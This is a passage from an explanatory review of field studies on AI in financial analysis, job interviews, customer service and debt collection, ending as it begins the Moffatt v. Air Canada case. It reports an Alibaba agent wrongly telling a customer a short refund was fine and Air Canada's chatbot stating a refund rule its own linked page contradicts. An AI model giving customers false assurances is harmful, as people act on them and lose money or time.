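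The decline was concentrated among analysts with a lot to process, namely those who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for at least two companies on the same day. It was weak or absent among the rest. The average team in the sample had three analysts and followed 22 companies, so a heavy workload is fairly normal in this job.

Richer reports also contained more conflicting evidence. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each piece of evidence as 1 if it pointed to higher earnings, −1 if it pointed to lower earnings and 0 otherwise. They measured conflict as the standard deviation of a report's scores, which is 0.4 for a report with eight positive scores and two zeros, and 1 for a report with five positive and five negative scores. Conflict rose after the launch, and reports with more of it had less accurate forecasts.

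Conflicting evidence can make a report more accurate. If a company has rising sales and a looming lawsuit, a report that mentions both gives a truer picture than one that mentions only sales. But the analyst has to check and weigh each extra signal and still produce a single forecast, with no more time to do it. Investors may have had similar trouble with information overload, since the abnormal trading generated by the FactSet reports fell after the launch by an amount equal to 21% of the sample average.

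### What the machine benchmark adds

The forecasts could also have got worse because Mercury supplied poor information. To separate the two explanations, Xue and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used it to predict the earnings that the human analysts had forecast, based on 45 measures of the signals in each report, the company's financial data and other analysts' recent forecasts.

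The random forest was slightly more accurate than the analysts overall, and its accuracy on FactSet reports did not fall after the launch, even for the busy analysts whose own forecasts had deteriorated. If the AI had filled the reports with errors or irrelevant material, the model should have become less accurate too. Since fatigue and time pressure don't affect the model, the result suggests that the reports still contained useful information and that people had trouble using it.

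The random forest benchmark is good evidence for human limits, but it doesn't rule out that the signals in the reports became less reliable. The model also had the financial data and other analysts' forecasts, which could have kept it accurate even if the signals got worse. A test that used only the signals from the reports would show more directly whether their quality had changed.

The problem was concentrated among busy analysts, which helps distinguish between the two explanations. Bad information from Mercury should have hurt everyone who relied on it, unless analysts with more time caught the errors. In that case, both explanations would be partly right, because the AI would be making mistakes that only people with spare attention could correct.

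### How much of the decline is due to AI

The researchers couldn't see who had used Mercury, only whether a report cited FactSet, which an analyst might do for an ordinary table of past earnings. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the analysts citing it after the launch may differ from those who cited it before. Analysts also chose whether to use FactSet. The researchers compared reports by the same analyst and accounted for changes at each company and brokerage, but this can't rule out that analysts turned to FactSet for their harder forecasts.

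Some checks support the AI explanation. Reports that cited the rival services Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ showed no similar shift, which makes an industry-wide trend less likely. Reports that cited FactSet also scored higher on AI-writing detection software after the launch.

Some analysts in the comparison group were probably using ChatGPT or similar systems, and Xue and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative. The argument holds for the richness of the reports, because AI use in both groups would shrink the difference between them. It is less convincing for accuracy, because Xue and colleagues also cite research in which general AI tools improved forecasts. If such tools improved the comparison group's forecasts, FactSet users' relative accuracy would have fallen even if their own forecasts had stayed just as good.

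## AI interviewers and the information employers get

When an AI conducts a job interview, its questions influence what information the recruiter later evaluates. The largest experiment on how this affects hiring took place in the Philippines, where many companies run their call centres.

### The call-centre experiment

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month. Of the 67,056 it found eligible, it randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The main results exclude the choice group and so compare 53,660 applications, as the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes.

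The AI interviewed applicants by phone. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. The AI and the human interviewers followed the same guide, which had up to 14 topics, such as commuting, shift work and previous jobs. Both could ask follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores, rated the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether to offer a job.

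| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |
| Share of starters still employed after a month | 82% | 82% | None |

The first three rows cover all applications in each group. For every thousand applications, the AI group had about ten more offers, ten more job starts and eight more people still employed a month later. The 95% margin of error for the difference in offers is about plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the true gain could be only half a point.

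The AI had technical difficulties in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Jabarian and Henkel kept those applications in the AI group's results, so these gains might have been larger with a more reliable system.

The last row of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows that people who started work were equally likely to last a month whether an AI or a human had interviewed them. The 17% gain in retention therefore comes from more people starting. In the paper, people who accepted an offer, including those who never started, were 6% more likely to stay if an AI had interviewed them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* instead applies that 6% to people who started the job.

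An employer can make more offers by lowering its standards, but the new hires would then probably be worse. In the revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in new hires' productivity. That result and the equal retention among starters count against the idea that recruiters became less selective. But one month is a short test in an industry where, by US estimates, up to 60% of workers leave each year.

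### What the recruiters expected

PSG also surveyed 173 of its recruiters about the effects they expected from AI interviews. Only 15% predicted more offers, while 49% predicted no change and 36% predicted fewer. For retention, 13% expected an improvement and 48% a decline. Most (61%) thought the AI's interviews would be lower quality.

In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian said that the recruiters all answered "absolutely no" when asked whether the AI would do well. The survey responses were more mixed, with about half of the recruiters expecting no difference in offers. Their pessimism is still striking because the survey took place after the experiment, and 133 of them had already evaluated AI-led interviews. Recruiters had a reason to hope the AI would fail, since it was doing part of their job.

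### How less noise could lead to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI's main advantage is consistency. If one recruiter always asks about night shifts and another often forgets, two equally suitable applicants will leave different records because of who interviewed them, a kind of variation called noise.

A standard statistical formula gives the weight that a rational judge should put on a noisy signal. If *V* is the variance of quality among applicants and *N* is the variance of the noise, then

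*w* = *V* / (*V* + *N*)

estimated quality = average + *w* × (interview result − average)

With *V* = 1 and *N* = 1.5, the weight is 0.40. A recruiter should estimate that someone who interviews two points above average is really 0.8 points above it, because some of the good impression is probably luck. If consistent questions cut *N* to 1, the weight rises to 0.50 and the estimate rises to one point above average.

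This can increase the number of offers even if standards stay the same. PSG's recruiters mostly decided whether each applicant was above a quality bar, rather than choosing the best few for a fixed number of places. Suppose the bar is one standard deviation above the average applicant, and that quality and noise both follow bell curves. With a weight of 0.40, the recruiter's estimates stay so close to the average that only 5.7% of them clear the bar. With a weight of 0.50, 7.9% do. Those who get offers are also slightly better on average, with a true quality 1.32 standard deviations above the average applicant's, up from 1.27.

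These numbers are only an illustration, but they fit the pattern of more offers and no loss of productivity. The effect depends on a high hiring bar. If a company accepts most applicants, less noise leads to fewer offers, because recruiters can identify more of the weak ones.

### Evidence from the transcripts

The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for human recruiters. It covered at least ten topics in 50% of interviews, while humans did so in 25%. According to the blog post *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, the January 2026 version of the paper found that the AI also kept closer to the guide's wording and order of topics. Jabarian suggested in the podcast that a human interviewer and an applicant shape the conversation together, while an AI brings the applicant back to its own questions.

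However, the AI's interviews varied widely in how many topics they covered. If half covered at least ten topics and the average was 6.8, the other half must have averaged fewer than four. Many were therefore either nearly complete or very short, and a recruiter reading a very short one would have learned little about the applicant.

Human recruiters were also much more likely to end an interview early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the office. This lowers their topic count but loses little useful information. If an AI goes on to ask about career goals after an applicant has ruled out the commute, it covers more topics, but the answers couldn't change the decision.

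The researchers also found that in human-led interviews, applicants were more likely to get an offer if the interview had more back-and-forth exchanges, and less likely if they asked a lot of questions or often said things like "mm". AI-led interviews had more exchanges, and applicants asked fewer questions and said "mm" less often. But these habits may mean something different when the interviewer is an AI. Applicants may say "mm" less often simply because there is no person to reassure. The podcast's host also questioned whether talking to a bot is a good test of how someone will treat a customer.

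Some of the gain may also have come from convenience. The AI was available at any hour, so applicants could do the interview as soon as they received the invitation. Many were applying to several recruitment companies, so a delay could lose them. More completed interviews would lead to more offers even if each interview was no more informative. The podcast Empiricrafting reports that the gains were especially large among people who applied online. This fits the convenience explanation, since walk-in applicants were already at the recruitment office.

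Applicants were interviewed sooner with the AI, but slower offers afterwards cancelled out the time saved. Among remote applicants who were eventually hired, the median wait from application to interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 days with a human. Recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after interviewing applicants themselves. The time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 days without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

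### Why the AI's interviews got less weight

Recruiters relied less on interview scores when the AI did the interviewing, although the formula implies that they should rely on them more if the AI's interviews are less noisy. Among walk-in applicants interviewed by a human, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10.0-point higher chance of an offer, after adjusting for test scores and other differences. Among those interviewed by the AI, the increase was 7.1 points. The corresponding figure for the English test rose from 11.5 points with human interviewers to 13.7 with the AI, although this change was only borderline significant.

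Distrust of the AI may be one reason recruiters shifted away from interview scores. Most recruiters expected the AI's interviews to be worse, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave an AI's output less weight than its accuracy deserved. The shift was strongest among recruiters who said that interviews mattered more to them than tests. If recruiters were wrong to discount the AI's interviews, PSG could have gained even more from using the AI.

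But the lower weight could also have been reasonable. A recruiter who meets an applicant in person notices things that a recording misses, so her own interview may tell her more even if its questions are less consistent. The scores also became less useful for telling applicants apart, because recruiters gave AI-led interviews fewer 1s, more 2s and about the same share of 3s. A three-point score is a crude record of what a recruiter learned, and someone who read a detailed transcript may have relied on its contents in ways the score doesn't capture.

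Less noise also does not by itself explain why the average interview score rose from 1.90 to 2.01, because removing random noise would not raise an average. Applicants may have performed better with the AI because it gave them more chances to show their strengths, or recruiters may have been more generous.

### The interviewer and the judge

Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted themselves, but a recruiter judging an AI-led interview had not been part of the conversation. The experiment therefore changed both who asked the questions and whether the interviewer also judged the interview.

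The second change, separating the interviewer from the evaluator, could affect decisions even without AI. A recruiter who spends 15 minutes with a dull applicant may mark him down for being dull, while a colleague reading the transcript would see only adequate answers. Interviewers may also make up their minds early and then ask fewer questions. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that professional recruiters' ratings of recorded interviews stayed too close to their impression of the first answer. Those recruiters had not conducted the interviews, so separating the roles doesn't remove this bias, but it could remove any bias that comes from the conversation itself.

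Jabarian and Henkel's design measures the effect of PSG's whole new procedure, although they write that it isolates the direct effect of automating the interview. The effect of the whole procedure is what another company copying it would want to know. To find out how much the AI's questions contributed, the researchers would need a group in which one recruiter conducts the interview and another judges the recording. If offers rose in that group too, a company could get some of the benefit by having its recruiters judge each other's interviews.

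Among 61 recruiters who handled at least 25 applications with each kind of interview, 69% made offers at a higher rate after AI interviews than after human-led ones. This shows that the higher offer rate did not come from just a few recruiters who were enthusiastic about AI interviews. But the recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews themselves and not the AI ones, so most of them could have been harsher on applicants they had met. Comparing only recruiters who handled both kinds does not rule this out.

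Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. This would be hard to hide if they can hear the recording, but a company could give them transcripts with the interviewer's identity removed.

On 1 August 2025, after the study but 17 days before the date on the paper, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG as Chief AI Economist, along with a five-year research partnership. The paper discloses this and states that PSG had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. The researchers registered the trial publicly, as *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025), just before it began, which limited their freedom to choose outcomes afterwards. A replication by researchers without ties to a recruitment company would still be valuable.

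### When the AI also grades the applicant

PSG's AI only asked questions, but the AI at micro1, an online recruitment platform, also assesses applicants. It interviews them for 30 to 40 minutes and then writes a report that rates each of their skills from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Recruiters can open the recording but rarely do, so they usually rely on the AI's assessment.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the platform. Two of the four researchers work for micro1. In both experiments, recruiters chose a shortlist, and a hiring manager then interviewed everyone on it without seeing the AI's report or knowing which group they came from. The outcome was the share of shortlisted applicants who passed this final interview, with no-shows counted as failures.

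The first experiment covered 1,108 people who had completed the AI interview for one of four technical jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a recruiter who saw only the résumé and an automated score for it, or to one who also saw the AI's report. Since everyone had completed the AI interview, differences in willingness to do one can't explain the result.

In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior programming job. The researchers invited 25,536 of them, chosen at random, to an AI interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to a recruiter. Each group's recruiters picked 35 people for the final interview.

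| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Whether the recruiter saw the AI's report | Whether applicants had to do an AI interview |
| People shortlisted | 140 | 70 |
| Pass rate without AI information | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| Gain with AI information | 17.5 points | 20.0 points |
| Standard error | 8.5 points | 11.8 points |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the first experiment, the range is about 1 to 34 points, so the report probably helped, but the benefit could be tiny or very large. In the second, the range is about −3 to 43 points. There, 19 of the 35 people shortlisted with AI information passed, compared with 12 of the other 35, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting for résumé scores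 and other characteristics makes both estimates larger and statistically stronger.

Group size might also explain part of the second result. The AI group was almost three times as large, and it's easier to find 35 good people among 25,000 than among 9,000. Aka and colleagues simulated this and found that it could account for 4.5 of the 20 points, or for none, depending on how they modelled applicants' quality.

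Differences between recruiters are another concern, because each recruiter worked either only with the report or only without it. The largest set any recruiter reviewed was 266 people, the size of the whole no-report group for one of the four jobs. If one recruiter handled each group, the gap could partly reflect which recruiter was better at choosing programmers.

The differences between the shortlists support the researchers' explanation. Recruiters who had the report chose people whose résumé scores were 5.6 points lower on average, but who were 25 percentage points more likely to have at least a mid-level rating in every skill. They were using the report to judge candidates on more than their résumés, and the hiring manager often agreed with their choices.

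Applicants can easily list skills on a résumé that they don't have. Among people who completed the AI interview in the second experiment, 21% had listed at least one required skill in which the AI rated them "Not Familiar", and 7.5% had listed all three required skills and were rated "Not Familiar" in each. To check these ratings, the researchers paid an independent programmer to read 60 transcripts and judge whether the applicant had shown any ability in each skill. The programmer agreed with the AI on 173 of the 180 judgements (96.1%) and was stricter on the other seven.

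The report seems to add the most information when a résumé is not very informative. Aka and colleagues used past data from the platform to predict who would pass a final interview. They measured how often the predictions ranked a random person who passed above a random person who failed, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Adding the AI's ratings raised this figure from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs.

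Neither experiment tracked people after they were hired. A hiring manager's verdict also comes from an interview, and people who do well in one interview may do well in another without being better programmers. The Philippine study is stronger on this point because it recorded whether people turned up for work and stayed.

### Who drops out

In the second experiment, 75% of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. They remained eligible, but in practice recruiters ignored them. The finalists' pass rate doesn't measure what the employer lost when these people dropped out.

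A rough calculation suggests that many suitable applicants dropped out before completing the AI interview. Roughly 6,400 people completed it, and 287 of them met the platform's standard for the job. If the 19,133 who didn't complete it were equally able, about 860 more would have met the standard. That assumption may be roughly right, because a person's predicted chance of passing had no clear relationship with dropping out once the researchers accounted for résumé scores and other characteristics. Losing those applicants may not matter to an employer with 35 interview slots, but similar losses might matter to one with 40 applicants for a specialised job.

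Women, people with more experience, and people with lower résumé scores were slightly more likely to drop out. Women's dropout rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher than men's, and all the recorded characteristics together explained less than 1% of the variation in dropout.

Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn profiles five months later. Of those who had dropped out, 16.0% listed a new job, compared with 21.1% of those who had completed the AI interview but failed it. If most dropouts had left because they had better offers, they should have listed new jobs more often. The researchers suggest that people who complete the interview are more motivated to find work. But some dropouts may have lacked a quiet room or a free 40 minutes, and the profiles came mainly from people with high résumé scores, who may not resemble the rest.

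The dropout rate doesn't measure how many people object to AI, because the other applicants had no interview at that stage, and any interview puts some people off. Avery and colleagues made a better comparison by randomly assigning 3,296 applicants for US technology jobs to no interview, a live online interview with a person, or a recorded interview with set questions and nobody on the other end. Compared with no interview, the recorded interview cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points. The live interview cut it by 17 points, though only 94 people were in that group.

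The recorded interview also deterred the most qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. A separate experiment with more than 600 people suggested why. Participants assumed that a company using recorded interviews would invite more candidates, which would lower their own chances, and they thought the process was less fair. These results may not apply to AI interviewers that hold a conversation, like those at PSG and micro1.

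The 5% refusal rate in the Philippines is far below both of these dropout rates. PSG's interview was shorter, and its applicants would have had to do an interview anyway. The micro1 interview was an extra step that moved work from the employer to the applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that it saved recruiters about 78 hours and took applicants about 4,200, or 53 hours for every hour saved.

### Letting applicants choose

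An employer could reduce these losses by letting people choose their interviewer. In PSG's choice group, 78% of those who chose picked the AI. Convenience was probably a large part of the appeal. If applicants didn't choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they preferred. That call may also have nudged some towards the AI.

In a survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, people gave the AI and human interviewers similar ratings overall. Those interviewed by the AI found it less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by humans). People who disliked the process may have been less willing to answer, though this would distort the comparison only if it happened more in one group than the other.

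Employers can also learn something about applicants from which interviewer they choose. Applicants who picked the AI scored lower on the later tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English compared with 3.37 for those who picked a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the experiment's data. In the model, an employer that ignores the choice hires more people, including more weak ones. If it treats the choice as evidence of ability, it hires more accurately, but weaker applicants do worse than if they had been assigned an interviewer at random. Combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results in the simulations.

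An employer that used the choice in this way would also penalise strong applicants who picked the AI only because it could interview them that evening. The gap in English scores is less than a quarter of a level on a six-level scale, so the choice is a poor guide to any one applicant's English. Every applicant already takes a test that measures it directly.

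## AI agents in customer service and debt collection

PSG's AI gathered information for a recruiter. In customer service and debt collection, the AI agent also speaks for the firm, and customers decide what to do partly based on what it tells them. If the agent can't finish a conversation, an employee takes over, which is called escalation. The employee gets the record of the conversation and has to deal with whatever mood the customer is in.

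### An autonomous agent at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's main online marketplace. It covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 text chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, people handled all the chats. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers had an LLM-based agent, while the other 345 carried on as before.

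Customers first met a simple rule-based chatbot, and those it couldn't help went on to a worker. Alibaba's system labelled each of these chats as eligible or ineligible for the AI agent. The eligible chats made up 5.8% of the total and involved standard problems, more than half of them about payments. The system labelled chats the same way for both groups of workers, so the researchers could compare the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled.

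Each worker with the agent supervised its chats on screen and personally handled the chats that were closed to the agent. Workers typically had about three chats running at once, so they couldn't watch everything. Two programs therefore also monitored the agent's chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests the agent couldn't deal with. Either program could hand a chat to the worker, and workers could also step in whenever they wanted.

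Chats open to the AI became about 15% shorter, but their average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Chats that people still handled became about 2% shorter, and their average rating rose by 0.091 points. Because there were far more of these chats, the overall average rose by 0.055 points, though this could be chance. If both effects stayed the same size, the overall change in ratings would become negative once the agent took more than about 18% of chats.

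Repeat contacts barely changed across the whole service. About 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days. For chats open to the AI, the estimated rise was 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. In a second analysis, by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

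The researchers think ratings rose on the other chats because the agent freed up workers' attention. Workers switched away from these chats less often, but they spent only about six seconds less per chat on other conversations, out of more than three minutes. Pay may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus on chats closed to the AI but were paid by volume on chats open to it, which gave them a reason to concentrate on the closed ones.

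### What the worker inherits

Workers took over 65% of the agent's chats. To compare the different kinds of takeover, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones handled entirely by people. They matched the chats on 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past ratings. The changes in duration below are the paper's logarithmic changes converted to percentages.

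| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |

A technical escalation happened when the monitor detected a request the agent couldn't handle. The worker needed extra time, but customers were as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person throughout. An emotional escalation happened when the monitor detected frustration or doubt about the service. These chats took longest, received the lowest ratings and led to more repeat contacts.

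Workers may have to correct an AI agent's mistakes, as one chat in the paper shows. A customer had paid 653 yuan but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem with it, so the customer had to ask again where the rest of the money was. The worker who took over found that the customer hadn't claimed a service fee, and refunded the difference.

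Emotional escalations also came later, after about seven exchanges between customer and agent, compared with about three for technical ones, judging by the averages. Workers then sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation and 10.0 after a technical one. An LLM that rated the transcripts classed workers as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 58% of technical ones. In the LLM's ratings, workers handling emotional escalations also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy.

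The researchers suggest learned helplessness as an explanation, in which people stop trying because they believe effort won't change the outcome. A worker who opens a chat and finds an angry customer may decide a bad rating is inevitable. But the difference in effort was modest, and there are other explanations. After seven exchanges, the customer has probably already supplied most of the details, so the worker has less to ask. Workers paid by volume also lose money by spending longer on a chat they expect to go badly.

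Workers who chose to step in did so about as early as in technical escalations, when customers were less upset, and put in about as much effort. Their chats led to repeat contacts about nine percentage points less often than emotional escalations did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Ratings for the two groups differed by 0.40 points, which could be due to chance.

Alibaba didn't assign the timing at random, so these comparisons can't prove that stepping in earlier would have improved the other chats. The groups also differ despite being matched on the first message, because everyone in the emotional group later became upset or doubtful, while many of the customers they were matched with never did. Part of the 0.93-point gap would therefore exist however well the worker handled the takeover. A better test would randomly vary how soon the monitor calls the worker.

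Better escalation also couldn't recover most of the lost satisfaction, because about two thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that the agent finished alone (weighting each row of the table by its share of chats). Customers in those chats came back no more often than usual, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to the agent's communication style.

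### When the AI only suggests text

Seven months earlier, Alibaba had tested a different arrangement, which Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Generative AI in Action*. An assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Only the workers could see these suggestions, which they could send unchanged, edit or ignore. The experiment ran from 23 January to 19 February 2024 and included 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random.

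Access to the assistant raised average ratings by 0.042 points and made chats 1.1% shorter. Workers ignored it most of the time, so these figures understate what it did when they used it. To correct for this, the researchers estimated

effect of use = (effect of access) / (increase in the share of chats where workers used the assistant)

The corrected estimate for ratings was 0.184 points, which implies that access increased use by about 23 percentage points. The correction assumes that access to the assistant didn't affect chats where workers didn't use it. Repeat contacts within three days didn't change.

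Ratings rose in this experiment, where a person stayed between the AI and the customer, and fell in the later one, where the AI spoke to customers directly. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments also differed in other ways. The assistant dealt with after-sales problems and helped mainly at the start of a chat, whereas the agent tried to run whole conversations.

The assistant also led customers to write shorter messages, send fewer pictures and reply more often with a brief confirmation. This is convenient if the AI has diagnosed the problem correctly, but if it hasn't, a customer who only confirms a suggestion may never mention the detail that would have shown the mistake. The rate of repeat contacts didn't change, which suggests that this didn't happen often.

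For the fifth of workers with the highest ratings before the experiment, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts, a loss that doesn't show up in the average ratings. It also made them spend longer away from each chat and reply more slowly later on, so Ni and colleagues think it disrupted routines that already worked well.

### AI callers and unpaid debts

Unlike customer service agents, debt collectors try to get people to pay. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls that a Chinese online lender made to borrowers who had missed a payment. The lender used both human and AI callers, and the data cover more than 22 million cases that began between April 2021 and November 2022.

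The lender's own rules created a natural experiment. If a borrower had 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, the AI kept the case almost permanently. Human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date at the latest. People who owe 299 yuan should be very similar to people who owe 301, so a sudden change in repayment at the cutoff probably comes from the change in caller. This method is called regression discontinuity. The researchers fitted a line to the cases on each side of the cutoff and compared the lines where they met it:

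effect = (expected repayment just below 300 yuan) − (expected repayment just above it)

The method would fail if borrowers on the two sides of the cutoff differed in some other way. The researchers found no significant jump there in five characteristics they checked, such as credit score and age. The result applies only to debts of around 300 yuan, which are among the smallest 5% or so of the lender's overdue cases.

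The lender ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. It randomly chose 10% of cases in which the borrower was late for the second time, and split them in half. Human callers handled one half throughout. The AI called the other half from day two to day five, and human callers took over on day six.

Both studies measured the money repaid as a share of the amount overdue. The researchers discounted later payments at 24% a year, so 100 yuan that arrived 30 days late counted as about 98. The table shows how much less the lender collected when it used the AI.

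| Days after the due date | Small debts, AI almost permanently | Larger debts, AI for four days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 5 points | 0.7 points |

The early figure for small debts understates the AI's disadvantage, because the AI also made the first calls on about 80% of debts just above the cutoff. The later figures partly reflect harsher tactics by human callers, who more often rang the borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents and colleagues. On day ten, the share of calls that went to these contacts was 16 percentage points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. Some borrowers may therefore have repaid because they were embarrassed in front of relatives. This tactic can't explain much of the nine-point gap on day two of the randomised experiment, since hardly any calls went to emergency contacts that day.

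In the randomised experiment, the gap grew to 12 percentage points by day five and shrank to two by day ten, after people had taken over. It barely narrowed after that, and 0.7 points remained after a year. On the lender's average overdue payment of 1,128 yuan, that would be about 8 yuan. The loss per borrower is small, but it's surprising that nearly a year of human calls didn't eliminate it.

Borrowers first called by the AI were also more likely to miss later payments. In the other group, 60% missed the next monthly payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those first called by the AI. For the twelfth payment, the gap was 1.3 points. Choi and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage to the borrower's relationship with the lender. However, the lender kept borrowers in the same group when they fell behind again, so those who started with the AI usually got AI calls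 again. The gap may come from these repeated calls, or from borrowers learning that a late payment leads only to a call from a machine.

To test whether any weak start has lasting effects, the researchers looked at first calls made on weekends and first calls made by inexperienced staff. These reduced repayment at first, by 1.5 and 1.1 points respectively, but the gaps soon closed. AI calls may therefore do a kind of harm that other weak starts do not. However, these human callers were still far more effective than the AI, and the researchers acknowledge that a person as ineffective as the AI might have caused the same damage.

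Improving the AI had little effect on the total collected. One series of upgrades raised repayments in the first five days by three points, but the human callers then collected about two points less on day six, and the remaining difference could be chance. The better AI had apparently persuaded the easier borrowers and left the human callers with the harder ones. A manager who compared only the callers' results before and after the upgrades might wrongly conclude that they had become worse callers.

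### Do promises to a machine bind less?

The AI and the human callers both tried to get borrowers to promise a payment. In the first call each borrower answered, the AI got a promise about 44% of the time, 21 percentage points less often than human callers. Borrowers were also less likely to keep the promises they made to the AI. Those who made it a promise were 13 points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to it and made no promise. With human callers, the difference was 25 points.

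Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, or less ashamed of breaking one. A European experiment fits this idea. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared perceptions of human and AI contact about debts among 3,514 people in eleven countries, but did not measure payments. Participants considered human contact fairer and more likely to make people reciprocate, although it also made them feel more stigma.

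The lender's data don't separate the sense of obligation from other explanations. Borrowers chose whether to promise, and the people who promised a human may have differed from those who promised the AI. The AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers could count promises to pay by the end of the next day. Human callers also had a financial reason to get promises, because a promise let them keep the case and the credit for collecting the debt.

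The AI also had limited conversational ability. Its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, 31 seconds less than human calls after adjusting for the time of day. Borrowers were about equally likely to hang up on either caller within ten seconds, so immediate hang-ups don't explain the difference. Human callers also called more often, but the researchers estimate that the longer wait between AI calls explains less than two of the nine points on day two.

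An experiment that separates people's dislike of machines from a machine's poor performance would have to use the same voice and script and vary only what people believe about the caller. Luo and co-authors did something close to this in a 2019 study that Choi and colleagues cite. Their AI sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but its success rate fell by 80% when it first said it was an AI. Knowing that the caller is a machine can evidently matter a great deal, at least when people are free to refuse the offer, but it is unknown whether it matters as much when the call is about a debt.

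### Newer voice systems

The lender's AI predated LLM callers. It recognised speech, sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. If a borrower shouted or complained about the calls, it had no suitable category and ended the conversation. Results from 2021 and 2022 are therefore a poor guide to how current voice agents would perform.

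No field experiment appears to have measured how much borrowers repay when an LLM calls them. Among newer studies, *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai voice agent trained to follow the legal steps of a collection call, such as confirming the borrower's identity before mentioning the debt. The agent can say only sentences approved in advance, which should prevent it from inventing a threat or a discount but also limits its ability to persuade. In *Everyone is unique* (2026), people scored a collector's performance in simulated typed conversations. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system for evaluating LLMs as negotiators that must agree on terms without knowing what the debtor can afford.

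LLMs may also be too generous. *EmoDebt* (2025) cites research in which they conceded more than human negotiators did. A lender would lose money on those concessions, but a borrower who would break a strict plan might keep to a lenient one. Only a trial with real debts could show which effect is larger.

LLM agents can conduct useful phone conversations, as Jabarian and Henkel found with job interviews, but those applicants wanted something from the call. In debt collection, a more natural-sounding agent might narrow the gap with human collectors by handling excuses better, but it might do little if borrowers respond mainly to knowing that the caller isn't a person. Choi and colleagues also raise the possibility that once people can't tell AI callers from human ones, they will assume every caller is a machine and cooperate less with humans too.

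### When the agent is wrong

Customers may also act on false information from an agent. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after travel.

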